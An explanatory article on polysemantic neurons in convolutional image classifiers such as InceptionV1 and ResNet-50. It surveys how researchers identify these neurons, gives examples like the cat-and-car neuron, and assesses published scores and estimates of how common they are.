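# Polysemantic Neurons and Dictionary Learning in Convolutional Networks

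## What is a polysemantic neuron?

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to two or more unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in a network that classifies photographs responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons complicate interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. An obvious way to analyze a network is to find out what each neuron detects, then use the weights to work out how later neurons combine those detections. This is harder when a neuron detects several unrelated things. Much of the early work on polysemantic neurons used convolutional networks, a family of image classifiers whose layers have a simple spatial structure.

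### Neurons in a convolutional layer

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, small blocks of weights that each cover, say, 3×3 neighbouring positions of the layer below. The network slides each filter across the layer's input. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the values under the filter, sums the products, adds a constant and, in most designs, replaces a negative result with zero (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU). Each filter produces one number per position, so a layer with c filters produces c numbers per position.

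*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on visual tools for inspecting networks, presents a layer's output as a cube of numbers, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the filter. Each cell is the activation of one filter at one position. A column through the cube contains the activations of all c filters at one position and is called the activation vector for that position. A flat slice contains one filter's activations at every position and is called a channel.

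Usage differs on whether "neuron" means a single cell or a whole channel. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works, uses it for the single cell. But all cells in a channel share the same weights, so they detect the same pattern in different places. For describing what a neuron responds to, it therefore makes more sense to count the whole channel as one neuron, a single learned filter applied at every image position. Other authors call this a "unit" or simply a "channel". At any one position, the neuron's value depends only on a limited patch of the image, its receptive field, which grows from layer to layer.

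### ImageNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet-50

The two networks that recur in this literature were both trained on ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a dataset of 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with a further 50,000 images for validation. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and 120 of the 1,000 classes are now dog breeds. Training on ImageNet therefore favours filters that help to tell one dog from another, which is why dog heads, snouts and fur appear so often in the examples below.

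*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the first network as GoogLeNet, now usually called InceptionV1. It has 22 layers with weights. Most of them are in "Inception modules", which send the same input through four parallel branches (filters of size 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5, and a pooling branch that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood) and place the four outputs side by side. There are nine modules, which interpretability papers label from mixed3a to mixed5b. The second, mixed3b, has 480 neurons on a 28×28 grid. The seventh, mixed4e, has 832 neurons on a 14×14 grid: 256 from the 1×1 branch, 320 from the 3×3 branch and 128 from each of the other two. A label such as 4e:55 means neuron 55 of mixed4e. The nine modules contain 5,488 neurons in total, few enough for a team to inspect every one.

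*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though the paper could not yet explain why. Conclusions drawn from InceptionV1 may therefore overstate how meaningful neurons are in general.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50. Each block in the network computes a function F of its input x and adds the input back through a shortcut connection, so the output is F(x) + x. The last convolutional stage has three of these blocks and ends with 2,048 neurons, each computed at every position on a 7×7 grid. The network averages each neuron's activation over the 49 positions and feeds the 2,048 averages to a final layer that scores the 1,000 classes. Researchers often study this stage because any information the network uses to tell classes apart has to pass through those averages.

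### Two ways to find out what a neuron detects

The simpler method is to collect a neuron's top-activating images. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) sets out the procedure formally. It runs a dataset through the network, records the neuron's activation at every position of every image, and keeps the K highest values. For each of these, it crops the image to a patch centred on that position and as large as the neuron's receptive field. Researchers then look at what the patches have in common.

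Inspecting a neuron's top K patches can miss concepts or suggest the wrong ones. A dataset without cars cannot reveal a response to cars, and Räuker and colleagues point out that every method of this kind depends on the diversity of its examples. The patches may also contain things that don't cause the activation. For example, a patch with a wheel usually includes some road. The top K can also leave out weaker responses. In mixed4e, the 50,000 validation images give 9.8 million activations per neuron, so the top 100 are about one in 98,000. If cars excite a neuron only half as much as cats do, those 100 patches may all show cats, and the neuron will look like a cat detector. In *DUNE*, a method for splitting neurons into parts, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) note that a higher K includes a broader range of activation strengths and may reveal more concepts.

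The second tool, feature visualization, dispenses with the dataset and constructs an image. Write f(x) for the neuron's activation on an image x, with its values at the different positions added up or averaged. Start with random noise and repeat the update

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where η is a small step size and the derivative gives, for every pixel and colour, the change that would raise the activation. This is gradient ascent. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains, it resembles ordinary training, except that the weights stay frozen and the image changes. It also reaches only a local maximum, because the problem is not convex.

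Without further constraints, this procedure mostly produces noise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the typical result as a kind of optical illusion for networks, full of fine patterns that strongly excite the neuron but appear in no photograph. The remedy is to keep the image closer to natural ones. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) maximizes f(x) − R(x), where R penalizes unnatural images, for example those with abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. *Feature Visualization* shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at each of 2,560 steps, so that only patterns that survive these small changes build up.

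The method shows what causes a neuron to activate, because everything in the finished picture either raised the activation or at least did not interfere with it. But a single picture shows only one local maximum. For neuron 143 of mixed4a, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert obtained what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they generated several pictures at once, with an added term that rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the common element was the texture of fur. The top-activating images supported this, and included a spoon whose surface resembled dog fur. However, rewarding differences can add unrelated details to the pictures.

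Such synthetic images help people predict a neuron's response, but less than natural images do. Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked participants to predict a neuron's response using strongly activating images as a guide. With synthetic images, participants were right 82 ± 4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with natural images, which the synthetic ones were meant to improve on.

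Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raise a more serious doubt in *Don't trust your eyes*. They made visualizations for the class outputs of InceptionV1, fed them back into the network and compared the activations, layer by layer, with those from photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthetic "cat" and a photographed cat were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of two different classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. The test covered only class outputs, where the right answer is known, so it does not show that visualizations of neurons in the middle of the network fail in the same way. But Geirhos and colleagues also point out that very little can be inferred about a function's behaviour elsewhere from its maximum, which applies mathematically to any neuron. A visualization of what activates a neuron most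 can therefore miss a second feature that activates it more weakly. They recommend using feature visualization to explore rather than to confirm hypotheses, and always looking at dataset images as well.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) recommends studying a neuron with both feature visualization and dataset images. The visualization shows what causes the neuron to activate, and the dataset images show how it behaves in practice and whether it reacts to a second kind of stimulus.

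### Features, directions and kinds of neuron

A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, such as a curve, a wheel or a floppy ear. Olah and colleagues propose that features correspond to directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If a₁, …, a_c are the activations at some position, the direction with weights v₁, …, v_c has the value v₁a₁ + … + v_c a_c there. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of one on itself and zero on all the others. Combinations of neurons can also be meaningful. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and visualized the sum, they got a black-and-white mosaic. The idea that every feature is a direction is still an assumption. *Zoom In* lists it among three claims that it calls speculative, but most methods for finding units that are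 easier to interpret start from it.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature; *Zoom In* uses the word "pure". The best-documented candidates are the curve detectors in mixed3b, each of which responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments for that reading. For example, when they rotated the images, one detector stopped firing and the next started, and they built a working imitation by setting weights by hand. Even so, they do not rule out a rare second stimulus, and calling any neuron monosemantic means only that nobody has found a second feature yet.

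A polysemantic neuron responds to two or more unrelated features. Neuron 4e:55, the cat and car neuron, is the standard example.

In between lies a case that is easy to confuse with it. A multifaceted neuron responds to several different-looking forms of one thing. InceptionV1 has a neuron for dog heads that fires whichever way the dog is facing, and Olah and colleagues traced how the network builds it. Over three layers there are two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each inhibits the other. Then a neuron takes input from both, and responds to either. (*Zoom In* itself uses "multifaceted" more broadly, as a cover term that includes polysemantic neurons. The narrower sense is more useful, because it keeps the two apart.)

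Nguyen and colleagues searched for a neuron's facets systematically by clustering the images that activate it and starting a separate visualization from the average image of each cluster. For the "grocery store" output neuron, the visualizations showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. They also report that neurons in higher layers have more facets than those in lower layers. The researcher sets the number of clusters beforehand, ten for the output neurons, so ten pictures do not necessarily mean ten facets.

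The dog-head neuron differs from the cat and car neuron mainly because left-facing and right-facing heads belong together and cats and cars do not, which is a judgement about the world. Their wiring differs little, since a neuron that pools left-facing and right-facing heads has a separate set of inputs for each, as one that pools cats and cars might. The judgement is usually easy. It is harder for shop fronts and heaps of apples, where the network's own outputs are ambiguous. It labelled some of the "grocery store" pictures as custard apple or fig first and as grocery store only second.

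### Class selectivity is something else

A monosemantic neuron can respond to many classes, because the classes are labels that people gave to photographs, and a feature need not line up with them. Consider a neuron that responds only to fur. ImageNet has 120 dog breeds, besides cats, bears and other furry animals, so the neuron may well respond to fifty or more classes with similar strength. Class selectivity, a score from 0 to 1 for how much more a neuron responds to its top class than to the others, is therefore not a reliable test of monosemanticity.

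The score also depends on how finely the dataset divides images into classes. PASCAL VOC, an older image dataset, has 20 classes, including a single one for dogs. The same fur neuron, with the same weights, would respond to only a handful of them.

A neuron can also be selective for one class while responding to several visual features. The "grocery store" output neuron, for example, identifies its class from apples, cashiers and car parks. A high selectivity score would mean that its activation is informative about the label, but not that a single visual feature drives it.

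### Why polysemantic neurons obstruct analysis

If we know what two monosemantic neurons detect, we can interpret the weight between them. In InceptionV1, the weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation are strongly positive along the curve, while the weights from early detectors with the opposing orientation are negative. The positive weights mean that, at each point along a curve, a shorter piece of curve with the same slant counts as evidence for the whole curve.

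Suppose the earlier and later neurons each have five unrelated meanings. Olah and colleagues observe that the single weight between them then amounts to 25 connections, one for each pairing of an earlier meaning with a later one, and that nobody can consider these separately. Training may have made the weight positive because wheels are evidence for cars, but the same weight also lets the earlier neuron's other four meanings excite the later neuron, and other weights may have to cancel this effect. A path through three such neurons has 125 combinations. These figures are upper limits, since many combinations may never matter on real photographs. The weights alone do not show which combinations matter, or which of those are useful and which are side effects.

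Polysemanticity also complicates experiments on single neurons. Ablation means silencing a neuron, usually by fixing its output, to see what the network loses. Ablating 4e:55 removes a signal for cats and a signal for cars together, so a drop in accuracy has no single explanation. Bağcı and colleagues describe the same problem with steering a network by changing the activation of one unit. Räuker and colleagues warn that interpretations of polysemantic neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete. This can happen when the top-activating images all show the neuron's strongest feature and the analyst looks no further.

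Polysemantic neurons can still be studied. Olah and colleagues describe the separate cases in which one fires and reason about its connections to some extent. For a full solution, they consider either "unfolding" a network, so that each meaning gets its own unit, or training networks that never mix their features. The second approach may have a drawback if, as they suspect, the mixing results from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

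## Which neurons respond to unrelated things?

Most of the evidence for polysemantic neurons consists of individual cases. Researchers collect a neuron's top-activating images, sort them into groups and judge whether the groups have anything in common. The cases below come from several ImageNet classifiers. Each is open to the objection that the groups may share a visual property nobody has noticed.

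### Clustering a neuron's top images

Nguyen and colleagues studied a variant of AlexNet, an eight-layer network. Its first five layers, conv1 to conv5, are convolutional. The last three, fc6 to fc8, are fully connected, so each neuron there takes input from the whole layer below and has one value per image. To find out what a neuron in one of the hidden layers (those before the output) responds to, they took these steps:

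1. Select the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activate the neuron most strongly. For a convolutional neuron, use image patches instead.
2. Record the layer's activation vector for each image, compress it to 50 numbers, and place all the images on a two-dimensional map on which similar ones lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest to the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
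5. Start gradient ascent from each average instead of from noise.

Gradient ascent climbs to a nearby local maximum, so different starting images can lead to different final images. In the convolutional layers and the output layer, the final images mostly resembled the clusters they started from.

Neurons in the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 often responded to unrelated things. For example, gradient ascent on neuron 22 of fc6 produced an image that looked like something between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated this neuron most included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, which are all found underwater, but its image clusters also contained bells, human faces and trucks. When Nguyen and colleagues started gradient ascent from an average of faces or of vehicles, the result still looked like a turtle with goggles.

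They then used two methods to trace which pixels caused the activation. One gave mostly noise, and the other highlighted outlines, including those of divers, sharks, a metal bell, human heads and the wheels of vehicles. Neuron 22 might therefore respond to several kinds of object, or to a round, goggle-like outline that most of these images contain. It might also be part of a code spread over many neurons, in which case its response alone may not mean much. Every starting point led to the same picture, which supports the shared-outline explanation, although gradient ascent may simply have reached the strongest of several maxima. Nguyen and colleagues did not determine which explanation is correct.

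### The cat and car neuron

*Feature Visualization* identified neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 by generating several pictures at once and rewarding differences between them. Write a_i(p) for the activation of neuron i at position p. For each picture, the method computes a table with the entries

G_ij = Σ_p a_i(p) · a_j(p)

Entry (i, j) of the table is large if neurons i and j are active at the same positions. The table thus describes which features occur together but not where. The optimization raises the neuron's activation in every picture while reducing the cosine similarity between the tables of different pictures.

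For neuron 9 of mixed5a, this procedure produced several types of ball, a varied but coherent set. For 4e:55, it produced cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later described the neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A cat's face and legs belong to the same animal, and a fox's face looks much like a cat's, so the neuron is polysemantic because it also responds to cars.

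The synthetic cars alone would be weak evidence, because rewarding differences can add unrelated details to a picture. *Feature Visualization* therefore shows the cars next to photographs from the dataset.

### Cases from Inception V3 and ResNet-50

Later work replaced inspecting individual neurons with procedures that can run on any neuron in a layer. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) examined Mixed 7b, a layer of 2,048 neurons near the output of Inception V3, a successor of InceptionV1. For a given neuron, they took the 100 images with the highest average activation from a reduced ImageNet with 130 images per class. They described each image by the activations of all 2,048 neurons, averaged over positions, and measured the distances between these descriptions. A clustering algorithm then merged nearby images step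 by step until the remaining clusters were further apart than a chosen threshold.

With a threshold of 15, the images for neuron 35 formed three clusters: apples, sports, and three images dominated by a net-like pattern. O'Mahony and colleagues discarded the net cluster because it had fewer than five images. They also removed outliers, which left 52 of the 100 images. The apple and sports clusters therefore cover only about half of the images that activate the neuron most.

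The number of clusters depends on the threshold, but some divisions are more robust than others. Images of apples and sports stay in separate clusters at any threshold from about 16 to 28. The images for neuron 1 split into general underwater scenes and scuba divers, which O'Mahony and colleagues consider related, up to a threshold of about 17 and merge above it. Neuron 16 responds to elliptical shapes on many kinds of object but gave only one cluster, so the procedure does not always separate images that show different objects.

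Another weakness is that the distances compare whole images across the whole layer, so most of what they measure may have nothing to do with the neuron in question. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50. Neuron 1028 responds to vegetation on the horizon, but distances based on the layer's activations also grew when one image contained an aeroplane and another a boat.

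For the cases below, Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 100 images with the highest peak activation and cropped each image to the part that caused the activation. They compared the crops using CLIP, a separate model that converts images with similar content into nearby vectors. Neurons whose crops fell into two well-separated clusters were candidates for polysemanticity. For every image, they also calculated how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to the response, and their method for splitting neurons is based on these contributions.

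The table lists the two groups of stimuli for nine neurons from these studies.

| Network and layer | Neuron | One group | Another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3, Mixed 7b | 5 | peacocks | vans |
| Inception V3, Mixed 7b | 27 | toilet paper rolls | faces of one dog breed |
| Inception V3, Mixed 7b | 35 | apples | sports |
| ResNet-50, last stage | 696 | dog faces | text or horizontal lines |
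| ResNet-50, last stage | 915 | badgers | ketchup and mustard on a hot dog |
| ResNet-50, last stage | 916 | two dogs together | bird wings |
| ResNet-50, last stage | 1381 | orcas | printed letters |
| ResNet-50, last stage | 1506 | white spots on dark round objects | white spots on bird wings |
| ResNet-50, last stage | 1929 | lipstick | boar |

The neuron numbers refer to particular trained copies of the networks. Training a network again would produce different filters, so neuron 1929 would respond to something else. Polysemantic neurons also occur outside convolutional networks. Bağcı and colleagues show a comparable one in DINOv2, a vision transformer.

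### Do the groups share a hidden property?

A car seen from the front looks a little like a face. Both are roughly symmetrical, with two bright round shapes side by side. If 4e:55 detected only that arrangement, it would be monosemantic, and "cats and cars" would be a poor description of it.

Olah and colleagues reject this kind of explanation because the visualizations contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. If two bright circles were enough, gradient ascent would not push the picture towards whiskers, and legs have no such circles. The neuron seems to respond to parts that cats have and cars lack, and separately to polished metal. This is not proof, since a picture can contain details that simply don't lower the neuron's activation, but the whiskers, fur and metal would all have to be incidental for the simpler explanation to hold.

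For neuron 1506 of ResNet-50, the objection may well be right. Dreyer and colleagues describe its stimuli as white spots, which appear on dark circular objects in one group and on bird wings in the other, and they consider the two groups more closely related than lipstick and boar. A dark dial with white marks and a speckled wing could be two examples of one pattern. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), which summarizes the ResNet-50 results in passing, instead lists clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground, which sound as arbitrary a mix as cats and cars. Whether 1506 counts as polysemantic depends on whether we name the objects or the pattern on their surface.

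Neuron 271 in the same layer is a similar case. Its images show toy windmills and dogs, and CLIP puts them in separate clusters. Dreyer and colleagues think the neuron responds to triangles, which occur in both the windmills and the dogs' ears. A measure that compares what the crops depict will overstate polysemanticity in such cases.

Captions have the same problem. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, built a system that captions a neuron's top images and asks a language model to summarize what the captions have in common. It failed on neuron 1880 in the last stage of their ResNet-50. That neuron's top images probably share a pattern of lines, but the lines are part of things like natural scenery, and the system missed them.

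The contributions from the layer below help somewhat in telling whether a neuron responds to one feature or several. If the same lower neurons drive the response to windmills and to ears, a single feature is the simpler explanation. For neuron 1506, the contributions fall into two groups, so partly different neurons drive its responses to dials and to wings. But separate inputs do not prove that there are separate features, since the dog-head neuron detects a single feature through two mirrored pathways.

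Peacocks and vans have no obvious common feature, nor do lipstick and boar, but the evidence for those neurons is weaker than for 4e:55 because it consists of sorted photographs. O'Mahony and colleagues also visualized neuron 35, but the result was not interpretable. Their clear pictures, which showed a round shape with a stem cavity and large green areas like playing fields, came from two directions they had computed from the apple and sports clusters. Each direction combines many neurons, including neuron 35, so the pictures show what activates the combination rather than what activates neuron 35 alone.

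*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, raises a more general form of the objection, pointing out that a network may use a coherent concept that has no natural description in human terms. Two groups of images could then be examples of the same concept in the network even if no person can say what connects them.

This is possible, but it cannot be tested without a specific proposal, because any two groups of images have something in common. Such proposals are easy to invent, so a useful one must make a prediction. For example, the long hair of a terrier forms roughly parallel lines, as do lines of text, so neuron 696 may detect parallel lines. If it does, plain stripes should activate it about as strongly as a terrier does. Similarly, if neuron 1506 detects white spots, white dots on black card should activate it strongly. Olah and colleagues ran this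 kind of test on the curve detectors of InceptionV1, using artificial curves on various backgrounds. The same approach could settle many of the cases in the table.

### What the strongest responses leave out

Which images count as a neuron's "strongest" depends on how researchers rank them. A neuron in the last stage of ResNet-50 has 49 activations per image, and researchers rank images by either the largest or the average. Suppose a small object gives an activation of 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere, while a texture gives 1 at all 49 positions. The object ranks higher by maximum (10 against 1), but the texture ranks higher by average (1 against about 0.2). O'Mahony and colleagues ranked by the average and Dreyer and colleagues by the maximum. Bai and colleagues note that the two rankings select different images, and that the choice of dataset also changes the selection.

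Researchers who look only at a neuron's top-ranked images can miss a second feature, whichever ranking they use. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) built a tool that displays every activation of an AlexNet-like network while it processes an image or a live video. The top nine images for neuron 2 of conv5 suggest a detector for dog faces and contain no flowers. Yet in one test image the neuron also responded to flowers on a blanket, which seem unrelated to dog faces. The top nine images for neuron 151 are all human faces, but it also responds to the faces of a cat and of lions, so the top images made a general face detector look narrower than it is.

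Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a similar case in the last stage of ResNet-50. Neuron 136 activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. The paper treats these as two distinct roles, but they may be more related than they look, since ImageNet has a class for dogsleds.

They also measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images. They ablated every neuron in ResNet-50 in turn, setting its output to zero, and recorded the change in accuracy and in loss (the error that training minimizes) for each of the 50,000 validation images. They then added up the sizes of these changes, whether good or bad:

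| Images with the highest activation | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 31% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 77% |

An image in the top 100 matters nearly eight times as much as an average one, but 100 images are so few that their combined share is tiny. A description based on them therefore leaves out nearly all of what the neuron contributes. The total includes a very large number of small changes, some of which may be side effects, so a weak activation does not necessarily have a meaning of its own.

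Looking only at the strongest responses can also make a neuron seem more mixed than it is. If half of the top images show clocks and half show birds, people will tend to name clocks and birds, even if the neuron responds to something that both contain. Checking weaker responses could correct this. White spots become the obvious explanation if 1506 responds moderately to dice, dominoes and spotted fabric, but not if it responds to clocks and birds without spots.

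In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) sorted a neuron's activations into several ranges, from weak to strong, and looked for a separate description of each. They found that the descriptions change with the range, and that a neuron that seems uninterpretable at its strongest activations may be interpretable at weaker ones.

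Looking at images with lower activations can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues report that the "ostrich" output neuron of their network also fires for leopards and lizards. But the validation set has only 50 ostriches, so at least 950 of any 1,000 top images must show something else, however good the ostrich detector is. When they started gradient ascent from clusters without ostriches, including one made up mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, it often produced ostriches instead.

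## How common are polysemantic neurons?

Published estimates of how many neurons are polysemantic in the last convolutional layers of ResNets range from a few hundred out of 2,048 to 31% of a sample of 128. The studies used different networks and measured polysemanticity differently. In some, researchers judged whether the stimuli that activate a neuron are related, while in others they computed a score from the similarity of the neuron's top-activating images.

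### Logical formulas checked by hand

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The network classifies scenes from the Places365 dataset rather than ImageNet images.

They described each neuron with a logical formula, using images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,105 different scenes, objects, parts and colours. The search for a formula works as follows:

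1. Enlarge the neuron's activation map to the size of the image and mark the positions where the activation is among the neuron's highest 0.5% across the dataset.
2. Compare the marked region M with the pixels C of each concept. The score is the area they share divided by the area that either covers, |M ∩ C| / |M ∪ C|, known as intersection over union.
3. Keep the ten best concepts, extend each with AND, OR or NOT and a further concept, and keep the ten best formulas. Repeat until the formulas contain ten concepts.

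For neuron 106, the best single concept is "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The ten-concept formula adds baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, excludes football fields, and scores 0.17. Across the layer, the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Even the ten-concept formulas therefore fit loosely, which Mu and Andreas attribute to noisy activations, neuron errors, or unlabelled concepts.

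A formula can use OR to join related concepts, such as tennis courts and baseball fields, so having many ORs doesn't show that a neuron is polysemantic. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected a random sample of 128 neurons along with their formulas. They judged that 40 of them (31%) responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Of the other 88, 50 had formulas whose concepts are related in meaning, and 10 detected a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 28 had formulas whose concepts seem unrelated but share a visual pattern. For example, the neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label.

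Someone who read only the formulas might have counted those 28 neurons as polysemantic too, which would have brought the total to 68 of the 128 neurons, or 53%. Sampling error adds less uncertainty. If the judgements are right, the share for the whole layer of 512 neurons is probably between 24% and 38%.

The 31% also covers only the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues found that a neuron's description can change at weaker activations, so a count over the whole range would probably include more neurons that respond to unrelated concepts.

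### Distances between image patches

Nobody can inspect every neuron of every network by hand, so several groups have tried to automate the judgement. Dreyer and colleagues scored all 2,048 neurons in the last stage of ResNet-50. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the CLIP vectors of each neuron's 100 crops into exactly two clusters. The score is

separation = (mean distance between crops in different clusters) − (mean distance between crops in the same cluster)

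If half the crops show lipstick and half show boar, the first distance is large and the second is small, so the separation is large. If all the crops show coral, as they do for neuron 712, the two distances are similar.

Dividing the crops made the groups more uniform for most neurons, but the gain was usually small. It was markedly larger for "a few hundred" of the 2,048, which is 10% to 20% of the layer if that means 200 to 400. Dreyer and colleagues did not state a cut-off, and choosing one requires a judgment about how large a separation counts. Zero would not work, because the algorithm always returns two clusters. Even when the crops form a single cloud, crops in different clusters will be somewhat further apart than crops in the same one.

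Using exactly two clusters also makes the score miss some polysemantic neurons. Neuron 1177 appears to have three features, so at least one of its two clusters still contains a mixture, and the division reduces the distances within clusters only slightly. Neuron 141 seems to have the same problem. It was one of five neurons that Dreyer and colleagues picked at random for closer inspection, and they considered three of the five polysemantic. Five neurons are too few for an estimate, but the result gives some reason to suspect that "a few hundred" is low. However, the score can also be high for a neuron with only one feature, such as neuron 271, which probably detects triangles in both windmills and dogs' ears.

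### Do the scores agree with people?

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, tested a related score against human judgement. SemanticLens is a method that represents each neuron by the average vector of its top image patches in a model such as CLIP. For polysemanticity, it divides the patches into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each to get s₁ and s₂, and computes

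polysemanticity = 1 − cos(s₁, s₂)

The score is 0 if the two sums point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Paid participants recruited online saw a neuron's top 20 patches and said whether they contained one theme, two, three or more, or no common theme. The researchers coded "one" as 0, "two" and "three or more" as 1, and "no common theme" as 0.5. Each task included a control question whose patches came from either one clear neuron or a mixture of two. The researchers discarded results from participants who got fewer than 72% of the controls right, leaving 85 of 108 sets of answers. They report correlations above 0.74 between human ratings and their scores, including those for how clear a neuron's theme is and how similar two neurons are. They also tried a score that measures how much more uniform the patches become after clustering, an idea close to the one behind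 the 2024 separation score, but it matched the ratings less well.

This is good evidence that the score sorts pictures roughly as people do. It is weaker evidence about the neurons, because participants saw the same patches as the model. Most people shown windmills and dogs would probably report two themes and be wrong about neuron 271 for the same reason CLIP is.

The study reports polysemanticity for whole networks as a percentage, which is the average of the neurons' scores on the formula above. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on a small part of ImageNet has a polysemanticity of 89.6%, which doesn't mean that nine in ten of its neurons are polysemantic.

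Averages can still help compare networks. The SemanticLens study found higher polysemanticity in narrow networks such as ResNet-18, which has 512 neurons in its last stage, than in wider ones. An equally narrow ResNet-34 also scored slightly higher than the ResNet-50 when both were trained on the small dataset (91.9% against 89.6%). But Dreyer and colleagues found signs of the opposite in 2024, when clustering improved the crops less for ResNet-34 than for ResNet-101. The networks and training data differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the ranking of two architectures may depend on the score.

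A figure for one trained network may also not hold for the same architecture trained differently. In the SemanticLens experiments, adding a penalty on the size of activations during training lowered the average for ResNet-34 from 91.5% to 67.0%. The same penalty lowered ResNet-50's average only from 89.3% to 87.7%, and left the average for VGG-13, an older convolutional design, almost unchanged (83.3% and 83.2%).

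### The Polysemanticity Index

Manan Gupta and Dhruv Kumar proposed a stricter score in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. The score is high only if the image patches that most activate a neuron form separate clusters, the clusters match class labels, and each cluster is easy to name. They applied it to layer3 and layer4, the last two convolutional stages of ResNet-50, using images from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes.

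For each neuron, they converted the top 50 patches into CLIP vectors, divided them into two to five clusters, and computed three quantities:

- **Separation (S).** For each patch, let a be its mean distance to the other patches in its cluster and b its mean distance to the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart. S is the average over all patches, for whichever number of clusters makes it highest.
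- **Class alignment (Q).** This is the normalized mutual information between clusters and class labels. It is 0 if knowing a patch's cluster says nothing about its class, and 1 if clusters and classes correspond exactly.
- **Nameability (D).** CLIP compares the average vector of each cluster with 1,602 short text prompts. D is the gap between the best and second-best match, averaged over the clusters.

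Each quantity can be above zero by chance. Gupta and Kumar therefore recomputed it on 20 randomized versions of the data, took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the results, and converted the original value x to

x̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = (x − μ) / σ

A value at chance level becomes 0.5. The index is the product Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂, so a neuron at chance level on all three factors scores 0.125.

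Scores were clearly higher in layer4, where the median was above layer3's 75th percentile. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth, but the index could rise even if neurons in both layers mixed features equally often. High-scoring neurons in layer3 tend to respond to textures and simple patterns, such as fur or latticework, while those in layer4 respond to objects such as dog faces and car wheels. Faces and wheels are more closely tied to class labels and probably easier to name, so two of the index's three factors would be higher in layer4 anyway.

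The nameability factor measures whether each cluster has a clear name but doesn't check that the names differ, so two clusters that both match "dog" could score well. The prompts also phrase each concept in six ways, so a clearly recognizable cluster may have only a small gap between its best and second-best matches if both are phrasings of the same concept.

The randomization for the separation factor cannot work as described. Gupta and Kumar rotate all 50 vectors together at random and recompute the silhouette score, but that score depends only on the distances between vectors, which a rotation doesn't change. Apart from small variations between runs of the clustering algorithm, the randomized scores should equal the original, so every neuron should score about 0.5 on this factor. Yet the paper reports that the factor separates real neurons in layer4 from randomized ones perfectly, with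 an AUROC of 1.000. (AUROC is the probability that a random real neuron scores higher than a random randomized one, so 0.5 is chance.) Either the code does something else, or the calculation divides tiny numerical differences by an equally tiny σ and produces large values of z. The paper also gives two different AUROCs for the complete index in layer4, 0.599 in the text and 0.987 in the table.

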